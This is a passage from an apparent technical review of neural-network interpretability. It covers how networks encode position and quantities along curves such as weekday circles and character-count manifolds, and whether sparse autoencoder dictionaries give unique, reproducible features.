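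This is good evidence that the small networks do not store positions in separate subspaces. It is weaker evidence for a pure magnitude code, because the onion edit also worked on large networks that did have separate subspaces. The edit learns a different scale for every coordinate, so it can change both the direction and the length of a symbol's vector between positions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports a more general problem with flexible nonlinear mappings. They matched a network's internal states to a proposed algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, while the success of linear mappings followed the network's performance more closely. A sufficiently flexible mapping can learn the task itself, so its success does not show how the network represents information.

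A later test found that direction does change with position. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) studied an LSTM, another type of recurrent network, trained to repeat 30,000 English words as sequences of phonemes (speech sounds). Phonemes later in a word changed the network's state less, as the onion account predicts. But the same phoneme changed the state in similar directions only at nearby positions, and at distant positions the directions were almost perpendicular.

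They therefore tested a "spiral" edit, in which a phoneme's vector shrinks and also rotates by a fixed angle at each position. The spiral edit turned real words into made-up ones 72% of the time, compared with 63% for the onion edit and at most 17% for separate subspaces. It turned made-up words into real ones 93% of the time, compared with 90% and at most 23%. The spiral edit has fewer adjustable numbers than the onion edit, so extra flexibility doesn't explain its advantage. Most of the advantage came from late positions, where the vectors have become short and hard to tell apart by length.

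The LSTM's code therefore lies between the two earlier proposals. Neighbouring positions have similar directions and differ partly in length, while distant positions have nearly separate directions. In recordings from human auditory cortex, Momeni and colleagues also found that the response changes less from one phoneme to the next later in a word, but they did not have enough data to test for rotation.

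Magnitude codes differ slightly from the sceptic's encoding. In a magnitude code, adding A at the second position always adds the same short vector to the state, so the response to that feature is steady. In both, several features lie along one line, and a later layer needs more than a projection to separate them.

### How common such codes are

Researchers have found few of these codes so far. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 papers with examples of features that lie along directions and six with counterexamples. Only one of the six, the GRU study, describes a magnitude code. Most of the others concern quantities that networks store along circles or spirals. None of the studies described here found the sceptic's offset encoding in a trained network.

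These counts don't show how often networks use such codes, because many researchers assume linear features when they choose their methods. The GRU results also come from small networks on a task that suits the code. An onion representation gives access to items only in order, while most tasks require a network to look up information in any order. Csordás and colleagues suspected that large language models might still use something similar, because these models have to fit many features into a relatively small residual stream, but did not test this.

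A code can also look nonlinear because the researcher has chosen the wrong variable. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its activations were only 62 to 75% accurate at identifying whether a piece was black or white, but 99% accurate at identifying whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was. A coordinate that follows ownership is high for a black piece on Black's turn and low for the same piece on White's turn, so it appears to respond erratically to colour even though it responds steadily to ownership.

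## Quantities stored along a curve

A unit can also respond most to one value of a quantity and less to values on either side. This happens when a network stores the quantity as a position on a curve that bends through several dimensions. Researchers call such a curve a *feature manifold* (a manifold is a smooth shape, such as a curve or surface), and call a feature that needs several coordinates *multidimensional*.

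### An hour on a circle

Suppose a network stores the hour of the day, h, as the point (cos 15h°, sin 15h°), so that each hour is a step of 15 degrees around a circle.

| Hour | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 3:00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 9:00 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| 21:00 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The first coordinate is the same at 3:00 and 21:00, and the second is the same at 3:00 and 9:00. Neither gives the hour by itself, but together they do. Rotating the axes doesn't help, because almost every value along any single direction belongs to two different hours.

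The dot product of the points for hour h and 3:00 is cos 15(h − 3)°. This is 1 at 3:00, falls to 0 at 9:00 and 21:00, and reaches −1 at 15:00. A neuron that subtracts 0.71 from this value and applies ReLU is active only between midnight and 6:00, and is most active at 3:00. Neuroscientists would call it *tuned* to 3:00. Eight such neurons, tuned to times three hours apart, cover the whole day, and two of them are active at most times. Twelve neurons would also work, as would eight tuned to times half an hour later, because no hour on the circle is special.

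A circle also makes some computations easy. Rotating it by 15 degrees moves every hour forward by one, so a single matrix can add an hour to any time. The dot product of the points for hours a and b is cos 15(a − b)°, which is largest when the hours are equal. To detect that a shop closes in an hour, a network can rotate the current time forward an hour and take its dot product with the closing time. This works for any closing time. If the network stored each hour as a single number, the product would be a × b, which grows with both hours instead of peaking when they are equal.

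### Days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features like this in language models. They called a multidimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as they expected for latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, as they expected for dog breeds. They called other multidimensional features irreducible. The hour circle is irreducible because its coordinates constrain each other. For example, if the first is 1, the second must be 0.

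Researchers grouped sparse autoencoder entries with similar directions and plotted the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use their circular representations of weekdays and months by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers then moved the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so finding a circle in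 a model's activations does not show that the model can calculate with it.

These circles contradict the idea that every feature has a single direction, but they are consistent with the idea that activation vectors are sums of features. Each circle lies in a two-dimensional subspace, and the network can add a point on it to other features as usual.

### Counting characters in a line

The most detailed study of such a curve is Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which examines how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails. The model has to count the characters since the last break, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit. Its input contains only tokens, with no character counts. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at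 widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku was predicting the breaks with high probability.

A linear readout of the residual stream after the second layer explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count. A linear readout can be this accurate even when the count is stored along a curve rather than a single direction. Similarly, height alone gives a person's position on a spiral staircase, even though most of their movement is sideways.

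In a dictionary of 10 million entries, the researchers found ten that follow the character count. Each is active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges get wider as the count increases. For most counts, two entries are active. The researchers compared these entries to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location.

They then averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions captured 95% of the variance. In the subspace they span, the 150 averages form a twisting curve. The ten dictionary entries alone reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each entry's direction.

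Gurnee and colleagues explain the six dimensions as a compromise. Along a single direction, 150 counts would need either very large values or gaps too small to distinguish under noise. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use far too much of the residual stream. A curve in six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable with vectors of similar length, but distant counts overlap a little, which is interference if each count is treated as a separate feature. The similarity between two counts drops below zero and then rises again as they get further apart.

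The model compares the count with the line width much as the shop example compares two times. Each line-break token stores the width of the line it ends, also along a curve. Certain attention heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, multiply the two curves by matrices that line up each count with a slightly larger width. The dot product is therefore large when the line is nearly full, and the head attends to the earlier line break. The same matrices work for any width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer did not line up the curves this way.

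A single boundary head gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, so the model uses several heads with different offsets. Their outputs add up to a new curve for the number of characters remaining, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variance. In the model's late layers, the length of the next word varies along directions almost perpendicular to those for the remaining space, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

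Several interventions support this account:

- Removing the count subspace from one early layer greatly increased the model's error when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. The researchers used random subspaces of the same size as a comparison.
- In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, they replaced the average vector for the true count with the average for another count. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.
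- Inserting the characters @@, which mark positions in records of code changes, drew the relevant heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar result for another model. Removing the model's count subspace made line breaking much less accurate, especially for wide lines, while removing a random subspace had no effect.

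The results are strong evidence that the model uses this subspace. They don't show whether the subspace contains ten features or one, because both descriptions predict the same effects.

### Ten features or one curve

The model can be described as having ten features, where the count depends on which are active and how strongly, or as having one curved feature, where the count is a position along it. Gurnee and colleagues regard these descriptions as views of the same object.

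With discrete features, researchers don't need to know in advance what to look for, because dictionary learning finds the features automatically. They can then trace which features affect a given prediction. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study the model with only linear readouts and interventions, and made no progress. Among other mistakes, they looked for the line width at every token, although the model represents it only at line breaks. For the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as choosing the next word, they used only discrete features.

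Comparing count and width is awkward to describe with discrete features. If the width also has about ten features, describing how the two sets interact in a single boundary head takes about 100 weights, and it isn't obvious from the weights that they all come from one operation. Curves give a shorter description, in which the head turns one curve so that it lines up with the other at a small offset. The researchers call the extra work of the discrete description a "complexity tax". But to draw the curve, they had to know the variable and measure it for every token, which is easy for character counts and hard for most concepts.

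### Whether models use the whole curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether the points between averages on a smooth curve are meaningful by moving activations in Llama 3.1 8B along fitted curves. When they moved activations along the curve from one day to another, the model's predictions passed smoothly through the days in between. When they moved activations in a straight line, the predictions jumped between days that are not neighbours. Distances along the curves also matched differences in the model's output better than straight-line distances did. For months, the correlation was 0.89 along the curve and 0.53 in a straight line. For people's ages, it was 0.999 along the curve and 0.36 in a straight line.

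However, Wurgaft and colleagues intervened in a late layer, where activations translate fairly directly into output. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the weekday circle in an early layer of the same model. There, the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether positions between the days on the circle represent the time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts for clock times, but these were at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the representation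 halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

This suggests that the weekday circle is seven separate states arranged in a ring. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are themselves discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

Models may also use a different curve from the obvious one. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is six months after August?" The model adds 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating the month circle by six steps. When the researchers copied the contents of the subspace holding the result into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and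 it never answered with a month. The sum lies on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12, and 28 neurons in one layer compute it.

This narrows the earlier result but does not overturn it. Engels and colleagues intervened on Mistral and an earlier version of Llama and showed that the circle encodes the starting day or month. A model can read the month from one circle and do the arithmetic on others.

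### Choosing directions inside a subspace

In the 2022 exchange, the defender wanted to find the basis in which a network computes. For a curved feature, one can often identify the subspace without finding a single correct set of directions inside it. Haiku's count subspace has six dimensions, so any six independent directions in it form a basis in the strict sense, and the ten features are too many to form one.

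In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) looks for functions of a known quantity that a linear readout can predict from the activations, and uses them to reconstruct the curve. These functions are defined only up to rotation, so he chose a rotation that makes them easier to read by keeping most of their values close to zero. For the release years of songs, films and books in Llama 2 7B, the rotated functions roughly separate the decades. For places in the United States, many of them pick out individual states. Steering along the time curve changed the years the model gave, which is evidence for the curve but not for the choice of rotation.

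In some newer dictionaries, each unit is a small subspace, or block, instead of a direction, so one unit can represent a whole colour circle. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies one such method, the block-sparse featurizer, to vision models. In the version that *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) examines, the method keeps the few blocks in which the activation vector has the longest components. Rotating the axes inside a block changes neither these lengths nor the reconstruction, so the method has no preferred axes within a block.

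Ordinary sparse autoencoders have to divide the circle up. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained them on points from a plain circle, and dictionaries with 4, 8 and 24 entries each covered it with overlapping arcs. More entries help because training penalises large coefficients. Exactly reproducing a point halfway between two neighbouring entries takes coefficients that sum to 1.41 with 4 evenly spaced entries, 1.08 with 8 and 1.01 with 24. The number of "features" found in the same circle therefore depends on the size of the dictionary. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra entries soon stopped helping. Michaud and colleagues could not determine which case is closer to real models.

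In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that, in Llama 3.1 8B, sparse autoencoders spread a curve over many more dictionary entries than the curve has dimensions. Among the entries for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so were active once a decade, while others responded to the decade. The researchers concluded that such entries should be interpreted as a group. They also suggested that separately trained dictionaries may disagree partly because a curve can be divided in different but equally good ways.

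The discrete features may still be the ones that later layers use. In the hour example, if a network had eight neurons tuned to particular hours, those hours would be special even though none are special on the circle itself. Gurnee and colleagues found some support for this in Haiku. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges, perhaps because the start of the line gives the curve a fixed end. Some features did split, with three covering the same range of about 20 to 45 characters but responding differently depending on the line width.

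Agreement between dictionaries is only indirect evidence, because similar training methods could divide the same curve in the same way whatever the later layers do. The weekday experiments are more direct, since they measured how strongly later layers react to changes at each point, and the seven days stood out. The boundary heads are a counterexample for at least one step of the line-breaking task, because they turn the whole curve with one matrix, which would work equally well if the ten features peaked at other counts. Showing that the ten features are special to Haiku would require finding later neurons whose thresholds fall at the same counts.

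## Whether the set of features is unique

The ten character-count features in Haiku came from dictionaries that researchers trained on the model's activations. Another dictionary, with a different size or different random starting weights, might produce other features. Mathematicians have found conditions under which activations determine a single dictionary. It is harder to tell whether real activations meet these conditions, partly because of how researchers train dictionaries.

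### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of coefficients f, one for each dictionary entry, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the vector:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the directions in the dictionary. The function σ sets most of the coefficients to zero, so f is a sparse code. In the simplest version, σ is ReLU. A TopK SAE instead keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

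Training adjusts both parts to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f). The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, where S(f) is usually the sum of the coefficients and λ sets the penalty's strength. A TopK SAE doesn't need this penalty because k already limits the number of active coefficients.

An encoder that only takes dot products with the dictionary directions and applies a ReLU can produce the wrong code even when the dictionary is right. For the three directions in the plane at 120 degrees to each other, it gives the right code for w₁ but halves both coefficients for w₁ + w₂. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct the code for w₁ + w₂ but make the reconstruction of w₁ twice as long as it should be.

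Papers often call dictionary entries "features". The rest of this section calls them entries, because the dispute is over whether they are the network's own features.

### When a sparse code is unique

When the dictionary is known, each vector has at most one code with k or fewer active entries if the smallest linearly dependent set of dictionary entries has more than 2k members. The size of that smallest set is called the *spark* of the dictionary. The condition guarantees uniqueness because if two different codes of this kind gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2k entries that equals zero, so those entries would be linearly dependent.

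The three directions in the plane add up to zero, and no two of them are linearly dependent, so their spark is 3. A representation that uses at most k directions is guaranteed to be unique if the spark is greater than 2k. This holds for k = 1 but not for k = 2, where w₁ + w₂ and −w₃ describe the same point.

In d dimensions, any d + 1 directions are dependent, so k, the number of active entries, can be at most d/2. GPT-2 small has 768 residual-stream coordinates, which would allow up to 384 active entries, but researchers usually train SAEs with far fewer. Directions drawn at random almost always reach the maximum spark.

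However, the condition assumes exact reconstruction. If two entries are almost parallel, a tiny error can swap one for the other even though they are linearly independent. Checking the spark of a large dictionary is also impractical (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025, *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*). Researchers therefore use related conditions, such as a limit on how much any two entries overlap. A stronger condition, the *restricted isometry property*, requires the decoder to roughly preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse code.

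The dictionary isn't known in advance, so it has to be unique too. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem for this case. For a dictionary with m entries, there is a set of k × C(m, k)² sparse codes that produces enough vectors to identify the dictionary, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from m. Any two dictionaries that meet the spark condition and reproduce those vectors exactly with k-sparse codes are the same apart from the order and scale of their entries.

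For 16,384 entries with 64 active at once, the formula gives about 10³⁶³ examples, far more than anyone could collect. Fewer may be enough. Song and colleagues generated data from 16 known directions, three active at a time, for which the formula gives 940,800 examples. With only 50,000, a TopK SAE recovered the directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. A ReLU SAE reached only 0.63 on the same data, so an SAE may fail to find a dictionary even when the data determine it.

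### Dictionaries of different sizes

Bricken and colleagues noticed that an entry in a small dictionary can split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which is called *feature splitting*. For example, one entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. If splitting continued indefinitely, the list of features would depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

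In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a list of features that is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and also used two published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by moving entries into it from a larger one, a method called stitching. If adding an entry reduces the reconstruction error, the smaller SAE was missing information that the entry carries. If it increases the error, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now counts it twice. For the two smallest GPT-2 SAEs, entries from the larger one tended to reduce the error when their cosine similarity with every entry in the smaller one was below 0.7.

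The SAE with 1,536 dictionary entries had 657 without a close counterpart in the SAE with 768. One of these entries responds to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than usual, while the larger SAE's rose by only 0.29. This is good evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, but not that no complete dictionary exists. The smaller SAE also had only 768 entries for 768 dimensions, which left no room for superposition.

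Leask and colleagues also argue that large dictionaries contain entries for combinations of features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, and every input has one of each. A dictionary with six entries can describe a blue square with two active entries, "blue" and "square", while a dictionary with nine can give every combination its own entry and use only one. The penalty on coefficients favours the single entry. If blue and square are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the coefficients of the separate entries add up to 2, while a single entry along the diagonal has a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41.

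To look for such combinations, they trained a *meta-SAE* on the 49,152 directions of another SAE instead of on activation vectors. It rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-entries. An entry for Albert Einstein combined meta-entries for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of an entry's meta-entries picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The meta-entries also resembled the entries of a small SAE trained directly on activations.

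These decompositions explained 55% of the variance in the directions, and the unexplained part may matter most. Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so a network needs something besides those properties to distinguish him from Einstein. The meta-SAE shows that entries have related directions, but two directions can be related even if neither is just a combination of simpler features.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

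A simpler test is to change only the random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order. An SAE's entries have no natural order, so they matched the entries of the two SAEs one to one with an algorithm that maximises the average similarity. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner when matched by encoder weights as when matched by decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

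Two SAEs with 32,768 entries each, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their entries. Two with 131,072 entries each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of a typical SAE's entries appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared entries had clear meanings. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

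Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more entries were active at once, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features a model truly uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly recommends that researchers present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition.

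Song and colleagues were more optimistic than Paulo and Belrose, reaching an average similarity of 0.80 between TopK SAEs trained on the residual stream of Pythia-160M. Much of the difference comes from how the two groups measured agreement. An average of 0.80 can include many poor matches. Song and colleagues also compared only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose required the encoders to match too. Song and colleagues used dictionaries half the size and chose the training settings that gave the most consistent results.

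They also found that frequently active entries are more reproducible. Entries active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for entries active more than 26,700 times per million.

Separate training runs can learn different dictionaries if the dictionary size is wrong, even when the data have a single correct dictionary. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, SAEs with 160 entries were trained on data made from 80 features. Their best entries matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but separate runs matched each other at only 0.77 because the spare entries differed between runs. With 80 entries for 800 features, the figures were 0.75 and 0.60.

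In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at which entries change by training 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different starting weights. They called an entry stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. The table compares different types of SAE. JumpReLU gives each entry a learned threshold and sets activations below it to zero.

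| Type of SAE | Active entries | Variance explained (%) | Stable entries (%) | Unstable entries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6 | 76.4 | 0.6 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4 | 62.0 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2 | 61.9 | 5.3 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 52.2 | 9.8 |

ReLU SAEs are the most stable here, as Paulo and Belrose also found, although Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent. ReLU SAEs need about three times as many active entries as a TopK SAE to explain a similar share of the variance, so a method can produce nearly the same dictionary every time without giving the best description of the activations.

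Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable entries damaged reconstructions and predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable entries to compensate for those being active less often. Many of the unstable entries responded to fragments of words. More training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

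The unstable entries still occupied similar subspaces across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues suggested that each SAE had learned different directions within the same region. To show that this could happen, they simulated data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run but usually divided the plane differently from run to run. The circles and curves in language models could cause the same problem.

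This explanation probably accounts for only part of the instability. In GPT-2, the unstable entries effectively spanned about 60% of the available dimensions, far more than the two dimensions of a plane.

A good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary's entries are reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the full version, but only 2% of its entries closely matched entries in the full version. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. They also proved that training on more data produces matching dictionaries if, among other conditions, training finds the best solution and only one dictionary achieves it. Because the proof assumes that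 the best dictionary is unique, it can't show that it is.

### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, started from the opposite end. They assumed that a true dictionary exists, which they called atomic, and worked out what rival dictionaries would have to look like. Their main uniqueness theorem assumes the following:

- Every activation vector is exactly a weighted sum of at most K directions from the atomic dictionary, and no weight is negative.
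- Any combination of up to 2K directions has a length of at least γ times the length of its list of weights, where γ is a fixed positive number. This implies the spark condition and also rules out directions that are nearly dependent. Rival dictionaries must meet the same requirement for the number of entries they use.
- Every set of K features occurs together in some inputs, and their strengths vary freely enough that a finite number of lower-dimensional slices can't contain them all.

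If these assumptions hold, any dictionary that describes the data exactly but is smaller than the atomic dictionary must use at least 2K entries for some input. Every exact dictionary must use at least K entries for some input, and one with the same size and the same K as the atomic dictionary must be identical to it except for the order of its entries. The proof connects each atomic direction to the other dictionary's entries needed to rebuild it. If the other dictionary always uses fewer than 2K entries, each atomic direction can be paired with a different entry, so that dictionary can't be smaller. Peng and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking program.

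The coloured shapes show why the third assumption matters. The dictionary with nine entries describes every input with one active entry, while the one with six needs two. If the six were atomic, the theorem would rule out the nine-entry dictionary, but it doesn't apply because no shape is both red and blue. Real features often exclude one another, as days of the week do. Text is also unlikely to contain every possible set of 100 features from a list of thousands.

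Another theorem has less extreme assumptions and applies to dictionaries that are approximate and too small to include every feature. It assumes that every input has exactly K active features, that no feature always accompanies another, and that feature strengths are spread over their whole range. An SAE with m entries whose error is close enough to the lowest possible then recovers each feature whose frequency is at least a constant times the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common features that smaller ones found and add rarer ones.

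The guarantee is weak in practice. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the combined frequency of all features after the first m is roughly proportional to 1/m, so the theorem covers a number of features proportional to √m. With m = 4,096 entries, it would cover 64 features if the unknown constants cancelled out. Simulated SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

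Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for finding similar texts. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on 90 million texts. Of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 entries, 73% for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger SAE, at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. When they matched entries by when they were active instead of by direction, the figures were 60% and 66%.

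They also trained SAEs on different collections of text, and pairs of dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For comparison, they used principal component analysis to find the main directions of variation in each collection. At most 15% of those matched, and the median was 1%.

One account of feature splitting uses the example of three related features, pet, dog and cat. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with one dictionary entry for these features learns a mixture that is active for all pets. With two entries, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no entry is active for every pet. With three, it can learn each feature separately. The general pet feature should therefore disappear as the dictionary grows and then come back.

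They found this pattern for words beginning with "a". In the SAE with 512 entries, one entry responded to 88 to 100% of the words in each of four groups: words starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 entries, new entries had taken over three of the groups, and the general entry responded to only 24 to 39% of the words in them. With 131,072 entries, a general entry again responded to at least 93% of the words in every group, and there were also separate entries for each group. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active entries as the largest, the general entry no longer disappeared. They concluded that feature splitting may happen mainly because codes are forced to be too sparse.

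This could explain much of what Leask and colleagues saw. The theory predicts that larger dictionaries will have new entries. Combined entries are harder for it to explain, but most of Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs used about 40 active entries regardless of size, which may have been too few. Nobody has yet shown that the Einstein entry would separate into simpler parts in a larger SAE with more active entries.

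The tests support a common core of reproducible features more than a complete atomic dictionary. About 30% of the entries in the 4,096-entry SAEs had no match in at least one larger dictionary. Such entries can be explained as mixtures under the theory, so they are weak evidence either way. Embedding models also perform a simpler task than language models, whose residual stream carries intermediate results from one layer to the next. Peng and colleagues left tests on residual streams to later work.

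### Why SAEs miss a unique answer

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) identifies three properties of ordinary SAEs that make their results unstable. Coefficients can't be negative, so a quantity that varies in both directions needs two opposite entries. Training doesn't prevent entries from being close to dependent. The encoder is too simple to find the right code reliably, as in the example with w₁ + w₂.

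They also proved that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and two entries may be active at once. The vector (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the sum of the first two entries, and it is also the sum of the other two. Two SAEs could therefore learn the same four directions and still represent the same vector with different active features.

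Their remedy has a part for each problem. It keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative, and adds a penalty that pushes entries likely to be active together towards being perpendicular. A final version also replaces the encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. They proved that two SAEs with low reconstruction error will have nearly the same directions and codes, apart from order and sign, if the data are varied enough and the entries are close enough to perpendicular in the combinations that occur. While checking the proof in Lean, they found that their original assumption about the variety of the data was too weak and replaced it.

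The table compares SAEs trained with different seeds. "Directions" is the average cosine similarity between matched entries. "Codes" is the number of entries active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either. Each version keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Version | Simulated data, directions | Simulated data, codes | Pythia-160M, directions | Pythia-160M, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
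| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Penalty on overlap | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On simulated data with a true dictionary, the full remedy works almost perfectly. On Pythia it gives the lowest reconstruction error but less agreement than an ordinary TopK SAE, and most of the benefit comes from allowing negative coefficients. Nelson and colleagues attribute the weaker result on Pythia to the difficulty of training on real activations, and suggest that the dictionaries may also be too small. It is also possible that the activations have no exact sparse dictionary for a better encoder to recover.

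Wang and colleagues tried to make dictionaries more consistent by putting the entries in a fixed order. They trained each SAE to reconstruct activations from only the first few entries as well as from all of them, which pushes the most useful entries to the front. In simulations, this raised the average match with the true directions from 0.48 to 0.81. On Gemma 2 2B, the early entries were more reproducible than those in SAEs that order entries only in groups, but the later entries were less reproducible.

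### How much the reconstructions lose

The exact uniqueness theorems require perfect reconstruction, and SAEs fall short of it. Researchers measure the effect by replacing a model's activations with SAE reconstructions and checking how much worse it predicts the next token. They often report the *loss recovered*, which *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines as

(L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model),

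where L_model is the model's normal prediction loss, L_SAE is the loss with reconstructions, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace the activations. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs recovered 91.5% with 768 entries and 98.0% with 98,304.

These percentages can make an SAE look better than it is, because they compare it with replacing the activations with zeros, which greatly increases the loss. If zeros raise a model's loss from 3 to 13, an SAE that raises it to 3.2 scores 98%. The increase in loss is more informative. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports increases of 0.08 to 0.24 nats (units based on natural logarithms) across nine models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the loss rises from 2.73 to 2.81, so the model typically gives the correct token about 8% less probability.

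The loss increases most for Pythia-6.9B, from 2.97 to 3.20. The unmodified Pythia-1.4B has a loss of 3.19 on the same number of predictions, so with the reconstructions the larger model does no better than one about a fifth of its size. Some of the increase comes from the very large activations in a few directions. Handling the direction of greatest variation separately cut the increase from 0.12 to 0.06 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but for most of the other models the reduction was 11% or less.

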